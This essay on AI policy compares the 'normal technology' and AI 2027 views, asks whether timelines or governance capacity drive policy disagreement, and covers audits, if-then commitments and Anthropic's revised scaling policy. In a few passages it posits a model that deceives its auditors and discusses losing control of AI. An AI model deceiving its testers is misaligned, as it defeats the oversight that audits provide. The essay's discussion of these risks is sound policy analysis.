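If benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, governments have many chances to intervene after a company has built a model. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer resilience to rules that try to prevent harm by controlling who has the technology. They borrow the term from Marchant and Stevens, who compare resilience with risk analysis, precaution and liability. Narayanan and Kapoor think regulators can't identify AI's risks well enough before deployment for risk analysis or precaution to work. They think liability is better, but that it's hard to prove what caused a harm.

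Their favourite example is phishing, in which a criminal tricks an employee with a convincing email. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketer from a criminal, so refusing would block honest users and complying would help criminals. Spam filters, browser warnings and staff training work better because they stop the attack regardless of who or what wrote the email.

They oppose *nonproliferation* policies, which limit how many people or organisations can obtain powerful AI. These include licences to build or distribute models, export controls, and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, they expect that enforcement would have to become harsher each year to stay as effective. They also worry about relying on a few models. A flaw in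 one would affect everything other companies had built on it, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. If someone leaked a restricted model, a society that had counted on the restriction would have few other defences.

Most of the resilience measures Narayanan and Kapoor recommend would make sense on any view of AI's future. They want governments to protect the free press, hire technical experts, require transparency from developers of high-stakes systems, collect reports of accidents and protect whistleblowers. But they also favour open model releases, more competition and several regulators instead of one, and they admit that these could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They would pursue these policies cautiously for now and be ready to change course. They don't think a compromise would help, because someone who fears superintelligence wants a few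 closely watched developers, while someone who fears that companies and governments will abuse AI wants power spread widely. A policy halfway between would carry some of both risks.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan explain that only their forecast about jobs rests on slow diffusion. Their view of misuse rests on the *offence-defence balance*, meaning whether attackers or defenders gain more from a capability. An attacker can do harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. Someone could therefore believe that offices will take fifty years to absorb AI and still want to keep a model that finds software flaws away from criminals.

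The journalist Derek Thompson holds roughly that combination of views. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote their essay in response to his *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). By their account, he accepts that AI is changing the labour market slowly, since growth is average, unemployment is below 5%, and employment and wages are rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. But he thinks the risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons justify "extraordinary" regulation, including limits on what companies can release.

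Kapoor and Narayanan's answer to him hardly depends on diffusion. They argue that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions would delay access by only a few months, and a government that wanted a longer delay would have to control open models and eventually AI research itself. Nuclear nonproliferation was enormously costly even with enriched uranium as a physical bottleneck, and AI has no equivalent. They also recall that the US government tried to restrict encryption software, which later became the basis of online banking. They do accept some delays, such as testing models before release under voluntary commitments, which could give defenders time to prepare.

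If new data showed firms and public bodies adopting AI much faster than Kapoor and Narayanan expect, they would have to revise their forecast about jobs, but nearly all their arguments against licensing would stand. The speed of adoption is therefore probably not their crux on licensing, though it looks more like one on product safety. They acknowledge that ordinary regulation might fail if adoption were so rapid that regulators couldn't act in time, which is why they call the rate of adoption a key metric to track.

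### Who sets the pace

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project argue in reply that Narayanan and Kapoor have studied the most cautious adopters, when the most aggressive ones will determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital needs committee meetings, a multimillion-dollar contract and training sessions to use an AI sepsis tool, but a doctor can just open ChatGPT. A chatbot is general and humanlike enough to fit into a working day the way a paralegal or a junior colleague does, often without the institution noticing.

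Narayanan and Kapoor respond that deployment, by which they mean only making a capability available, is different from diffusion. A company can release a new capability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but that doesn't show how many of them use it, for how long or for what. Both sides cite statistics, nearly all of them about use and all from 2025 or earlier.

| Who cites it | Group | Figure | What it counts |
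|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Doctors | 76% | Used ChatGPT for clinical decisions |
| AI Futures Project | Legal professionals | From 19% to 79% in a year | Had adopted AI |
| AI Futures Project | Programmers | 62% | Already used AI to help write code |
| AI Futures Project | Government employees | 51% | Used AI daily or several times a week |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | US adults, August 2024 | 40% | Used generative AI |
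| Narayanan and Kapoor | US working hours, same study | 0.5–3.5% | Time spent using it |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Doctors, 2024 | About 12% | Asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | ChatGPT users | Under 1% on any given day | Used the "thinking" models, almost a year after release |

The two figures for doctors can both be right, because "clinical decisions" covers much more than second opinions. The low figure had risen only one percentage point in a year, which suggests that doctors are not rushing to hand over their judgement. The figures from AI Futures still show that professionals will take up AI without waiting for permission. Neither set shows whether patients recovered faster or firms produced more.

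Alexander and his colleagues doubt that time spent is the right measure. They point out that the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and that a government official could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in one session. This is a good reason not to dismiss the 0.5–3.5% figure, but it also makes diffusion much harder to measure, because we would have to know which sessions mattered.

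The evidence on AI's economic effects is more recent than the evidence on its use. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows twelve indicators of whether AI is pushing the economy towards explosive growth. In July 2026 it reported "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". A firm can adopt AI widely without moving any of these indicators. AI was already writing 30% of Microsoft's code in 2025, according to its chief executive, Satya Nadella, but that figure does not measure output or profit.

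Narayanan and Kapoor would expect the Stanford result. AI Futures would expect roughly the same result at this stage, because its scenario doesn't need factories or hospitals to change first. The adopters that matter in that scenario are AI companies, politicians and their staff, and the armed forces. AI companies face little regulation, know better than anyone how to use the technology and have strong reasons to use the newest models immediately. METR found in 2026 that Anthropic's capability scores had been growing at nearly twice their earlier rate. That finding fits the argument about AI companies better than anything in the surveys does, but it doesn't show how much of the speed-up came from Anthropic's own use of AI.

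Narayanan and Kapoor don't regard AI that improves itself as a crux. In their guide, they argue that a system can't overcome obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design. Their original essay gives drug testing as an example of learning that requires experiments on people, and a smarter model doesn't make patients in a trial respond sooner. But they concede in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if such self-improvement happens.

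### Speed limits and distant dangers

Alexander and his colleagues also deny that the feedback loop must always be as slow as it was for self-driving cars. A teenager learns to drive in a few months, and some are passable after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. They suggest that AI has taken longer because it learns less from each example, and they see no reason to assume that its learning efficiency will stop improving at the human level. If future systems learn as efficiently as people do, or more so, they could need far less time than the decades of feedback that self-driving cars required.

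The comparison makes AI look slightly better than it should, because a teenager arrives at the first driving lesson with sixteen years of practice at seeing and moving. Even a system that learned quickly would have to drive a huge number of miles to show that it kills fewer people than human drivers do, because fatal crashes are rare. Better data efficiency would therefore speed up product development a great deal, but it would speed up adoption less where regulators or insurers demand a track record. It would speed up adoption most where nobody demands one, such as in AI research inside a company.

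Narayanan and Kapoor did not answer the point about data efficiency. They thought the reply mostly did not address their argument, and they chose not to rebut it point by point. They did offer to continue in moderated conversations, a format they had used eight to ten times in a year.

The two sides also disagree about how far ahead to prepare. Alexander and his colleagues couldn't get Narayanan and Kapoor to commit to a date for transformative AI, so they guessed 50 to 100 years, based on the original essay's analogy to the gap between industrialisation and electrification. They then argued that even a crisis 25, 50, 100 or 200 years away deserves some preparation now. People today wish that earlier generations had built more nuclear power stations and prescribed fewer antibiotics. AI Futures accepts that the case for preparing is weaker for distant risks, because they are harder to foresee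 and prevent, but doesn't think it disappears.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a detailed scenario for 2035 or 2045 is meaningful only to someone who already holds the other side's worldview. They would rather build defences that work without a forecast. Neither side's case for basic precautions depends much on a date, since Narayanan and Kapoor refuse to give one and AI Futures would want the precautions even if its own dates were wrong by a century. Dates probably matter more when a precaution has a serious downside, such as slower growth or a monopoly for a few developers.

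AI Futures objects to the resilience argument itself, more over control and danger than over timing. Alexander and his colleagues ask whether a government that wanted to tighten sanctions on terrorist groups quickly after an attack would find it easier with a few large banks or with thousands of cryptocurrencies. They conclude that spreading a technology widely doesn't obviously help a state respond to surprises. They also say that hardly any safety group wants to ban open models while leaving corporate ones alone, because these groups expect corporate models to become dangerous first. Rules for large companies, or a treaty between the United States and China, would reduce both the risk of losing control of AI and the concentration of power. If so, the trade-off that leads Narayanan and Kapoor to reject compromise is less severe than they think.

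### Why they see no middle ground

Many readers have looked for a position between *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote the latter, warn that mixing the two risks producing an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". They see each as a coherent account of how technology affects society, so if they turn out to be wrong, they will probably be wrong altogether and not by a few years. They were puzzled when the disappointing launch of GPT-5 in 2025 won them new supporters. Their thesis is that effects will be slow even if capabilities advance rapidly, so neither a weak model nor a sudden breakthrough should change how convincing it is. They also suggest that theirs may already be the moderate position, since they expect AI to matter about as much as electricity did.

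But the same guide says that the economic and safety halves of their argument overlap very little, and that a reader can coherently accept one without the other. Thompson did this. It may be impossible to average two theories of how AI changes the world, but plenty of people can hold intermediate policy views without being confused.

*Lab vs. Life* reduces the normal-technology view to a choice and a prediction. The choice is to keep people in charge of AI and not skimp on safety. The prediction, which is about capabilities, is that there is no fast path to AI so general and intelligent that it stops behaving like earlier technologies. Someone who expected such AI in 2028 could hardly assume that it would spread as slowly as electricity did, because it might build its own products and help firms reorganise around it. The argument from slow deployment therefore seems to depend on a belief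 about arrival dates, at least for the most powerful kind of AI.

### What the two camps agree on

Narayanan and Kapoor accept something close to this in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which they published in Asterisk on 12 November 2025 with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen of *AI 2027*. The essay grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025 at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington, where participants looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then brought the five together and wrote the first draft.

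The joint essay defines *strong AGI* as something like "humans in the cloud", meaning AI that can learn, adapt, generalise to new situations, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as top humans. It would also do virtually everything people do, as well as they do but faster and more cheaply. This is a higher bar than matching skilled humans. Both sides agree that AI will be broadly a normal technology before strong AGI, and that strong AGI built and deployed within the next decade would not be normal at all. They disagree about whether a company could build strong AGI before the world had absorbed weaker earlier systems. Narayanan and Kapoor think that building it requires a feedback loop with the real world, which limits the pace. *AI 2027* predicts that progress will accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates AI research.

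Kokotajlo's median for strong AGI was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035. When they published *AI 2027* seven months earlier, their medians had been 2028, 2031 and 2031. Narayanan and Kapoor gave no median, but they expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next fifty years. That expectation rules out strong AGI before about 2075, at least forty years after the other three forecasters' medians.

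They nevertheless agreed on a fairly long list of policies. They want developers of frontier AI to be required to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors to test systems during and at the end of training. They also want stronger protection for whistleblowers, a legal safe harbour for independent safety researchers, and governments that hire people who can follow what AI companies are doing and how AI is spreading. They agree that nobody should give today's AI autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons. All five also want governments to watch for rapid, secret progress inside a company. *AI 2027* argues that automated research could cause an explosion of capabilities, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect obstacles such as a shortage of real-world data to hold it back, but they all think secrecy would be dangerous if such an explosion did happen.

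This is good evidence that people with very different timelines can support some of the same governance proposals. These five support mandatory audits despite a forty-year gap in their timelines, so timelines are not a crux on audits, at least for them. The near-term agreement is especially credible because the workshop participants were looking for disagreement.

The policy list is weaker evidence than the near-term forecasts. The authors wanted to give legislators something that people with different timelines could accept, so they left out whatever they couldn't agree on. The list omits licensing, slowdowns and limits on open-weight models, and in other work the authors are far apart on such measures. Narayanan and Kapoor reject licensing, while Lifland's group has argued that a pause or substantial slowdown is urgent if automated AI research is near. Five writers who had debated one another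 repeatedly are also a poor sample of the people who fight over AI laws, many of whom work for companies that would have to pay for the audits.

The agreement had also produced little law. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that they had not yet seen concrete federal action in the United States, even on transparency, auditing and safe harbours for researchers.

### Telling the two futures apart

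At the end of the joint essay, the five said they were working together on metrics to help show in advance which of the two futures was coming. No joint set of metrics seems to have appeared since. The nearest thing is CRUX, a project introduced in April 2026 that tests AI on long, messy tasks that benchmarks leave out, such as building and shipping a real product or dealing with a government bureaucracy. The accompanying paper, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues' *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), has eighteen authors, including Kapoor and Narayanan but none of the *AI 2027* authors.

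Tests like these are hard to interpret without full records. In May 2026 Google claimed that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues wrote in their newsletter that the "single prompt" was many thousands of lines long. Google had not released the code or the logs, so outsiders could not check whether the agents had copied an existing system.

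Even a perfect test of capabilities might not show which camp is right. If AI passed every CRUX task next year, AI Futures would probably take it as strong support for its view. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that capabilities are necessary but not always sufficient for large effects, and would wait to see whether workplaces reorganised. All five already agree that AI may saturate most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, so benchmark results would do little to settle the disagreement, however much they change each person's forecasts. The rate at which AI research speeds up inside companies looks like a better test, because AI Futures predicts an enormous acceleration and Narayanan and Kapoor have said that self-improvement would count against their view.

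### Agreeing for different reasons

Even if the two camps can't settle their disagreement soon, they may still be able to act together. Legal scholars call this an *incompletely theorised agreement*, in which people agree on a particular decision without agreeing on the principles behind it. The idea comes from constitutional law, where Cass Sunstein used it to explain how judges with incompatible philosophies can still agree on how to decide a case. In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied it to the rift between researchers who worked on present problems with AI, such as algorithmic bias and facial recognition, and those who worked on the long-term effects of advanced AI. Stix and Maas suspected that people had exaggerated the rift, but argued that the two groups could cooperate on selected policies even if it was real.

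The joint essay's support for audits is an agreement of this kind. Kokotajlo can support them because auditors inside an AI company might notice an intelligence explosion in time to stop it, and Narayanan can support them because regulators know too little about how AI systems fail. Neither has to persuade the other, or to accept a policy he thinks harmful in exchange for something else, which is the compromise that Narayanan and Kapoor consider hopeless. Their guide says that common ground on policy is more important than agreement in beliefs, and that there is little hope for radical measures without the relatively easy ones.

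Such an agreement becomes harder to keep as a law gets more specific. Suppose a legislature passes the audit law and an auditor reports that a new model deceives its testers. The law has to specify whether the company may still release the model. If a failed audit blocks the release, the law becomes a form of licensing, which Narayanan and Kapoor oppose. If the company can publish the report and release the model anyway, someone who expects strong AGI in 2030 may feel that the law failed the only time it mattered.

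## The case that governance capacity matters as much as timelines

Governance capacity has four parts: the expertise to see what is happening, speed in adopting rules, power to enforce them, and coordination between rivals. For example, catching a new model that deceives its testers takes a skilled auditor and a legislature that passed the audit law in time. The discovery makes people safer only if an agency or court can stop the release and a rival developer doesn't release something just as dangerous a month later. Two people who both expect AGI in 2030 can disagree about any of these four parts, and so end up on opposite sides of the same bill.

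### Four doubts under one timeline

Doubts about government expertise weaken the case for licensing most. A licensing agency has to judge whether a particular model is safe enough to release, and an adviser who thinks its staff can't do this will expect it to approve dangerous models and delay harmless ones. The same doubts can make audits more attractive, because audits are one way for officials to learn. Such doubts can also lead to harsher rules, such as a cap on the computing power used to train a model, which is crude but which an inspector can check without knowing what the model can do. Even writers who disagree about nearly everything else in AI want governments to hire more experts.

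Many specialists doubt that governments can keep pace with AI, which counts against any proposal that needs a new law. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a Policy Delphi, a survey in rounds meant to map disagreement among experts rather than produce a consensus. Twenty-nine European policymakers, academics, think-tank staff and industry people took part in mid-2024. Of those who answered the first round, 81% thought AI would probably develop too fast over the next ten years for governments to keep up. One pointed out that the EU's AI Act had taken years to draft and that many people still thought it rushed. Another replied that the complaint about regulation lagging behind technology is old and not always true, since a law can set out values that any new technology has to meet.

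Governments can move much faster when they already have the power they need. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reports that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government used its export-control powers to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, though it later lifted the restrictions. Someone who doubts that Congress can pass an AI law in time may therefore still support measures that a president can order, though a president can also cancel them.

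A law passed in time may still go unenforced. In the second round of the Delphi study, participants rated what would keep the EU's rules working as technology changes. Resources for enforcement ranked highest, with 84% calling them somewhat or very important. Only 61% said the same of a technology-neutral definition of AI, which EU legislators regard as a main way to keep a law from becoming outdated. Several participants complained that the EU had enforced its existing privacy law weakly.

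The Delphi panel also shows that people can doubt governments and still want rules. In the second round, 80% rejected continued reliance on industry self-regulation, although most of the first-round panel expected governments to fall behind. The panelists seem to have concluded that governments need more capacity, not that they should regulate less. Only two people from industry answered the first round and one the second, so a panel with more of them might have concluded the opposite. The study didn't compare the effect of beliefs about capacity with that of timelines.

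*The Four Fault Lines in AI Policy* (Rinehart, 2024), an essay published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, treats timelines as only part of one fault line. The other three are the cultural gap between Washington and San Francisco, the meaning of "existential risk", and the wish to "get ahead of" a technology before its harms appear. Rinehart describes about a dozen meetings with people loosely connected to effective altruism, a movement many of whose members worry that AI could cause human extinction. Most of the people he met had definite dates in mind for AGI, but they disagreed strongly about what those dates implied for the risk.

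Rinehart was most surprised that existential risk was the main motive for nearly all of them, and he found it odd that they knew so little about the law. US courts have sometimes treated computer code as speech, and he thinks all AI regulation raises First Amendment problems. Only one person he met was aware of this argument, from reading his work. Rinehart's main example is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill to regulate the most advanced models. He thought it probably violated the First Amendment; the Stored Communications Act, which limits what service providers may disclose about their customers; and the dormant Commerce Clause, which stops states from unduly burdening interstate trade. The governor vetoed the bill, so no court ruled on these questions.

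*Governing AI R&D* (2025), a legal analysis of how lawmakers could restrict AI models and research, finds other parts of the Constitution less of an obstacle. It concludes that limits on releasing models are unlikely to raise an equal protection question, though requiring official approval may entitle developers to fair procedures. It also says that Congress must provide the authority, that the agency would have to act quickly, and that the Atomic Energy Act offers a precedent for classifying AI research.

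An adviser persuaded by Rinehart could expect AGI in 2028, fear it, and still think a state licensing law would waste the little time left. But the objection about interstate trade applies only to state laws. State legislatures have so far moved faster than Congress on AI safety, so the laws passed soonest in the United States may also be among the easiest to challenge.

Doubts about coordination matter most for a pause. If one company or country stops and its rivals carry on, the pause may only change who builds the dangerous system. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of superintelligence, propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research. Because the parties don't trust each other, verification is a key part of the plan. Two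 advisers who both expect superintelligence soon could disagree about such a treaty because only one of them thinks inspectors would catch a secret training project. In the Delphi study, 86% of the panel of European experts wanted robust global governance of AI by the end of the decade, but only 28% thought it likely.

### Will the rule arrive before AGI?

In the planning argument for timelines, a rule's value depends on its chance of coming into force in time, so the argument already includes a lead time, the years it takes before a government is enforcing the rule. To see how much the lead time matters, suppose as a simple model that AGI has the same chance of arriving in each year until it does. If the median wait is *m* years, the chance that AGI has still not arrived is one-half after *m* years, one-quarter after 2*m* years, and so on. If the lead time is *L* years, the chance that a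 government is enforcing the rule before AGI arrives is therefore 0.5^(*L*/*m*).

| | Lead time of 6 years | Lead time of 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| Median wait of 4 years | 35% | 71% |
| Median wait of 14 years | 74% | 91% |

With a six-year lead time, the two forecasters are 39 points apart. With a two-year lead time, they are 20 points apart, even though neither has changed her mind about AGI. Capacity matters as much as timelines in the narrow sense that cutting the lead time by two thirds has the same effect as tripling the median wait, because the formula depends only on the ratio of *L* to *m*.

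A slower government makes timelines more important only up to a point. The gap between these two forecasters peaks at about 43 points when the lead time is around ten years. Beyond that it shrinks, because even the forecaster with the longer timeline increasingly doubts that the rule will arrive in time. If a government would never enforce the rule, the date of AGI doesn't affect the rule's value.

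Whether this changes anyone's vote depends on how much harm the rule does and how well officials would enforce it. Suppose an audit law does 3 units of harm, measured in whatever the two forecasters care about. If a competent agency is enforcing it before AGI arrives, it also does 10 units of good.

| Government | Lead time | Chance that the agency is competent | Expected good, 4-year wait | Expected good, 14-year wait | Who supports the law |
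|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow but competent | 6 years | 80% | 2.8 | 5.9 | Only the forecaster with the 14-year wait |
| Fast and competent | 2 years | 80% | 5.7 | 7.2 | Both |
| Fast but incompetent | 2 years | 30% | 2.1 | 2.7 | Neither |

Timelines are a crux only under the slow but competent government. Even there, the forecaster who expects AGI sooner is the one who opposes the law, since she thinks it will come too late. Someone who knew only her timeline would probably have guessed the opposite. (In practice she might look for a faster measure instead of opposing all of them.)

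The model assumes a constant yearly chance, but real forecasts don't have one. Halstead's forecast for the Automated Coder rises from 60% by January 2030 to 80% by January 2035, whereas a constant yearly chance would take it to about 90%. The formula would therefore somewhat understate a slow rule's chance of arriving in time if applied to his forecast. The model also leaves out the good a late rule could still do, particularly in a slow takeoff. And it treats lead time as independent of the technology, though a frightening AI system might persuade a legislature to do in three months what would otherwise have taken three years.

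### How long laws actually take

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in June 2024. The Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, began only in August 2026. The Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply in August 2026, and those for AI in products such as medical devices in August 2027. The EU has since postponed the first group to December 2027 and the second to August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

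New York has been much faster. In March 2025, legislators introduced the RAISE Act, which requires frontier developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The table applies the formula to these lead times, measured from each proposal.

| Rule | Lead time | In time, if the median wait is 4 years | In time, if it is 14 years |
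|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | 1.8 years | 73% | 91% |
| EU enforcement powers over general-purpose models | 5.3 years | 40% | 77% |
| EU duties for high-risk uses | 6.6 years | 32% | 72% |
| EU duties for AI in regulated products | 7.3 years | 28% | 70% |

The comparison is a little unfair to the EU. Its original proposal had no specific duties for general-purpose models, and the European Parliament backed such rules only in June 2023, about three years before the enforcement powers began. The AI Act also covers far more than the RAISE Act. New York may have moved faster partly because its law requires little of developers, some of which, such as Anthropic, already published plans of this kind voluntarily. An adviser with a short timeline might therefore have to choose between a modest law that takes effect in time and a demanding one that probably won't.

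The postponement also shows that lead times can grow after a law has passed. Ojanen and colleagues argue that a regulation stays useful mainly because legislators remain committed to it and fund its enforcement, and they warn that the EU's package of amendments might remove some of the tools authorities need. People who estimated in 2024 how long the high-risk duties would take to come into effect were wrong by a year or more, even if they were right about AI.

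The Delphi study discusses a problem with waiting for more certainty about AGI, known as the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, nobody knows what harm a technology will do, and by the time the harm is clear, the technology is so widespread that it is hard to regulate. People who expect AGI in twenty years can therefore have a reason to start now on a law that will take a long time to pass.

### Rules that wait for a capability

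People who disagree about when AI will reach a given capability can still write a rule that doesn't depend on the date. Under an *if-then commitment*, a developer whose AI model has a certain capability must have certain safeguards in place, or delay the model until they are ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains it in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Companies can adopt these commitments voluntarily, and regulators could enforce them.

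His main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The "if" is a *tripwire capability*, here the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The "then" is that the developer may offer the model only in ways that would reliably prevent even a determined user from getting such advice, and must store it so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that can't do both shouldn't release or even store the model, and will probably have to pause further development when it sees warning signs.

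People with very different timelines can accept a rule that requires safeguards only once AI reaches a certain capability. Someone who expects that capability next year expects important safeguards soon, while someone who expects it in 2060, or never, expects to pay for little more than some testing. Karnofsky calls this an appealing compromise between them. The rule can also speed up the response to a danger, because the legislature or company has decided what to do before the danger appears.

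The approach relies heavily on tests. Researchers can't run the ideal experiment, in which novices with basic equipment would try to make and release an actual weapon, some with the model's help and some without. They can give people similar laboratory tasks with a harmless substitute, but that is slow and expensive. They can also record novices talking to a human expert and check whether a model gives equally good answers. Most often, they ask the model questions about biology and chemistry. These questions are deliberately easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is probably safe, but a model that passes may or may not be dangerous.

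An if-then rule reduces the need to agree on when AGI will arrive, but not the need to agree on how fast AI will be improving at that point. Safeguards take time to build, so the developer has to start before the model reaches the tripwire, and how long before depends on how quickly models are improving. Suppose better security takes two years to install. If models take three years to get from the first warning signs to the tripwire, the developer can wait for the signs. If they take six months, it has to start earlier, based on a forecast, or accept an eighteen-month pause.

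### Anthropic's changed pledge

Anthropic built its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, on commitments of this kind, and said it would pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this promise always had an escape clause, though many people understood it as unconditional. At first the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened it to cover any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pause commitment.

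Anthropic (2026) gave reasons that correspond closely to the parts of governance capacity. Its tests could not show whether models had crossed the thresholds. By then its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are released before such studies finish. Governments had moved slowly and were prioritising growth and competitiveness. A single company might also be unable to achieve some of the strongest safeguards. For example, Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND says that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible".

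The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds the argument that if one developer paused and the others did not, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It still promises to delay a "highly capable" model, but that promise now depends on its competitors as well as on what the model can do. It will delay if it has a significant lead and can't yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all its relevant competitors can make such a case and it has not yet matched them.

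Anthropic's working test for "highly capable" is whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. This threshold could be hard to apply. METR estimated Anthropic's recent speed-up at between 1.5 and 2.8 times. That is a different measure, but an estimate that uncertain could fall on either side of a threshold of two.

None of these reasons involves a change in when Anthropic expects dangerous AI. If they are the real reasons, the company gave up its pledge because it had lost confidence in tests, governments and coordination. That would make this a fairly clear case of views about governance capacity changing a position while the timeline stayed the same. But not everyone accepts these reasons. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky's post about the change on the forum LessWrong, thought people were ignoring the money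 that Anthropic's leaders stood to make when the company went public.

Other critics said the pledge had never been worth much. One commenter recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy was binding, and argued that the company had not committed to anything if it could change the policy whenever it liked. Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. These complaints are about enforcement. If a company sets a threshold at which it will stop, someone outside the company still needs the power to make it stop.

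Anthropic's defenders in the same thread largely agreed. One said that the plan had always relied on voluntary policies turning into regulation, which now looked extremely unlikely. Another said that political will for slowing AI down had fallen well short of what people had hoped. A critic answered that Anthropic's leaders could help create that will by telling the public that a pause is possible and desirable. This seems partly right, since a company that tells legislators nothing can be done about its rivals makes action less likely.

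Williams and Freund, writing for the research group GovAI, were at first rather negative about the new policy but became more positive. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer honesty about constraints to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also like the policy's regular public reports on risk. But they note that Anthropic still largely evaluates itself, and they worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the reports. They add that if the problem is collective action, as Anthropic argues, the company should push harder for regulation.

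*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for AI legislation and argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Amodei wants government agencies or outside organisations to carry out mandatory tests. Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models, delayed early training of its next model by six weeks, and introduced a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model for research on future ones. Amodei said the six-week delay was proactive and not a response to a particular danger.

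*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares jumped on the news. The episode weakens the argument that no developer can afford to slow down alone, but doesn't refute it, because six weeks gives rivals little time to catch up and Amodei called the delays costly.

### When a major government might step in

Forecasters have estimated one part of governance capacity directly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts and superforecasters predicted when the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The median superforecaster also gave a 50% chance by 2030.

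Those who expected a restriction early thought dangerous capabilities had already arrived, since Anthropic had voluntarily withheld its Mythos model. They thought the earliest plausible trigger was the EU's new powers under Article 93 of the AI Act, which let the Commission make a provider restrict or withdraw a model. Those who expected it late thought that voluntary restraint by companies would replace government action, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product rather than whether a company may release it. Neither group mentioned AGI in these arguments, although beliefs about capabilities clearly affect the first.

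These dates are reassuring or alarming depending on one's timeline. The institute's experts put AGI at around 2050 if it comes this century, so their median date for a restriction falls two decades before it. AI Futures says a Superhuman AI Researcher is likely in 2027. The panel's numbers give less than a 25% chance that any of the three governments will have blocked a release by then. The two forecasts can't simply be combined, because the panel's figure averages over many futures in which AI develops more slowly. If AI were about to take over AI research, governments would probably have more reason to act and might act sooner.

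A restriction on one release would also show much less capacity than a working licensing system. The US order against Fable 5 came two days after the survey closed and did not count, because the model was already public. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that later in June the government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, so that safety evaluations could come first, and that OpenAI began with a small group of trusted partners. Both the forecasters who expected governments to step in and those who expected companies to hold back voluntarily could claim this as a success.

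## Beliefs about danger, and values, among people with similar timelines

Dario Amodei thinks AI agents could do enormous damage within a year, and Eli Lifland thinks AI could take over AI research in 2027. Both want governments to require outside testing of frontier models. But Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible (*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, 2026), while Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Their timelines are too similar to explain much of this disagreement. They differ mainly on how hard it is to make advanced AI safe, and on what to do if China doesn't slow down.

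### Who wants a pause

The table sorts four people by their timelines and by whether they want a pause in frontier AI research now. All four have stated both views in their own words.

| | Wants a pause now | Does not want one |
|---|---|---|
| Short timeline | Lifland | Amodei |
| Long timeline | None of the four | Narayanan and Kapoor |

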